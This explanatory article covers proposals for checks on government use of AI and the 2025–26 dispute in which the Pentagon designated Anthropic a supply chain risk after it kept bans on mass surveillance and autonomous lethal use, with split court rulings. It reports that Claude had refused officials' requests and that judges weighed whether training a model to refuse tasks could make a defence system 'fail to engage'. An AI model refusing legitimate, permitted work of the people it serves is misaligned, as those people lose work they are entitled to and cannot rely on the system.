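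**Equal access.** Amodei wants anyone facing government action to have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. Courts and legislatures need equally capable AI too. Without it, a judge with a few clerks can't check 5,000 pages of justification that an agency's AI wrote overnight.

Amodei suggests giving a court or legal review panel an off switch for weapons, or training the systems to respond to legitimate oversight. He would ban all domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

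### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Congress has not settled most of these questions, so two of them became the subject of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The military had used Anthropic's Claude models under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

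On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the service. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The government then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

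The government mainly argues that a commander has to know whether a system will work. Anthropic could train a future model to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had already refused requests from officials. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for an exception. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, who argues that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

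Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions without human control, and that surveillance law was not written for what AI can now do. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At a hearing in May, its lawyer argued that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

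The courts reached opposite results. The table draws on the California order and on National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the law at issue | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
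| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |

Judge Rita Lin in California accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found no real sign that it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a risk. On March 4, a day after the formal decision, Michael emailed the company about a new contract, saying the two sides were "very close".

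In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the broader law covers a supplier that "manipulates" a product, whatever its motive, and that training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulation. He wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that is open about its restrictions.

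The judges also described Anthropic's power over its models differently. Lin found it undisputed that the company can't see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. Katsas was concerned with what Anthropic can build into a model through training. Both can be right, because a company with no access to an installed model can still train the next one to refuse. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which reduces that risk, but no test covers every situation in a war.

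The government's argument is a good reason to end a contract but a poor reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. Lin found that neither the narrower law nor the Constitution allowed the government to do that. The appeals court's reading also applies well beyond this dispute. According to National Law Review's analysis, the government could use it against a software company merely because the company can cut off customers who don't pay. Under the same reading, the government could exclude AI developers from federal work because of some of the safeguards that frontier AI bills call for them to build into their models.

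Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Without waiting for the court to decide, Congress could limit the designation to suppliers that act with hostile intent or hide what they have done to a product, and leave the Pentagon free to drop any supplier whose terms it dislikes.

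Congress should also arrange separate AI contracts for itself and the courts. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply its models to all three branches of government through the General Services Administration, an executive agency. That agency suspended the models on its shared AI platform as soon as Trump gave the order, so a legislature that buys AI this way could lose access because of a dispute between the president and the supplier.

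Finally, lawmakers could decide for themselves whether to allow the two disputed uses. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" protects the public only as well as the law does, and the government can currently buy Americans' personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk. Amodei wants Congress to close that loophole. If Congress did, the Pentagon's contract language would rule out that kind of surveillance, whichever company supplied the model.
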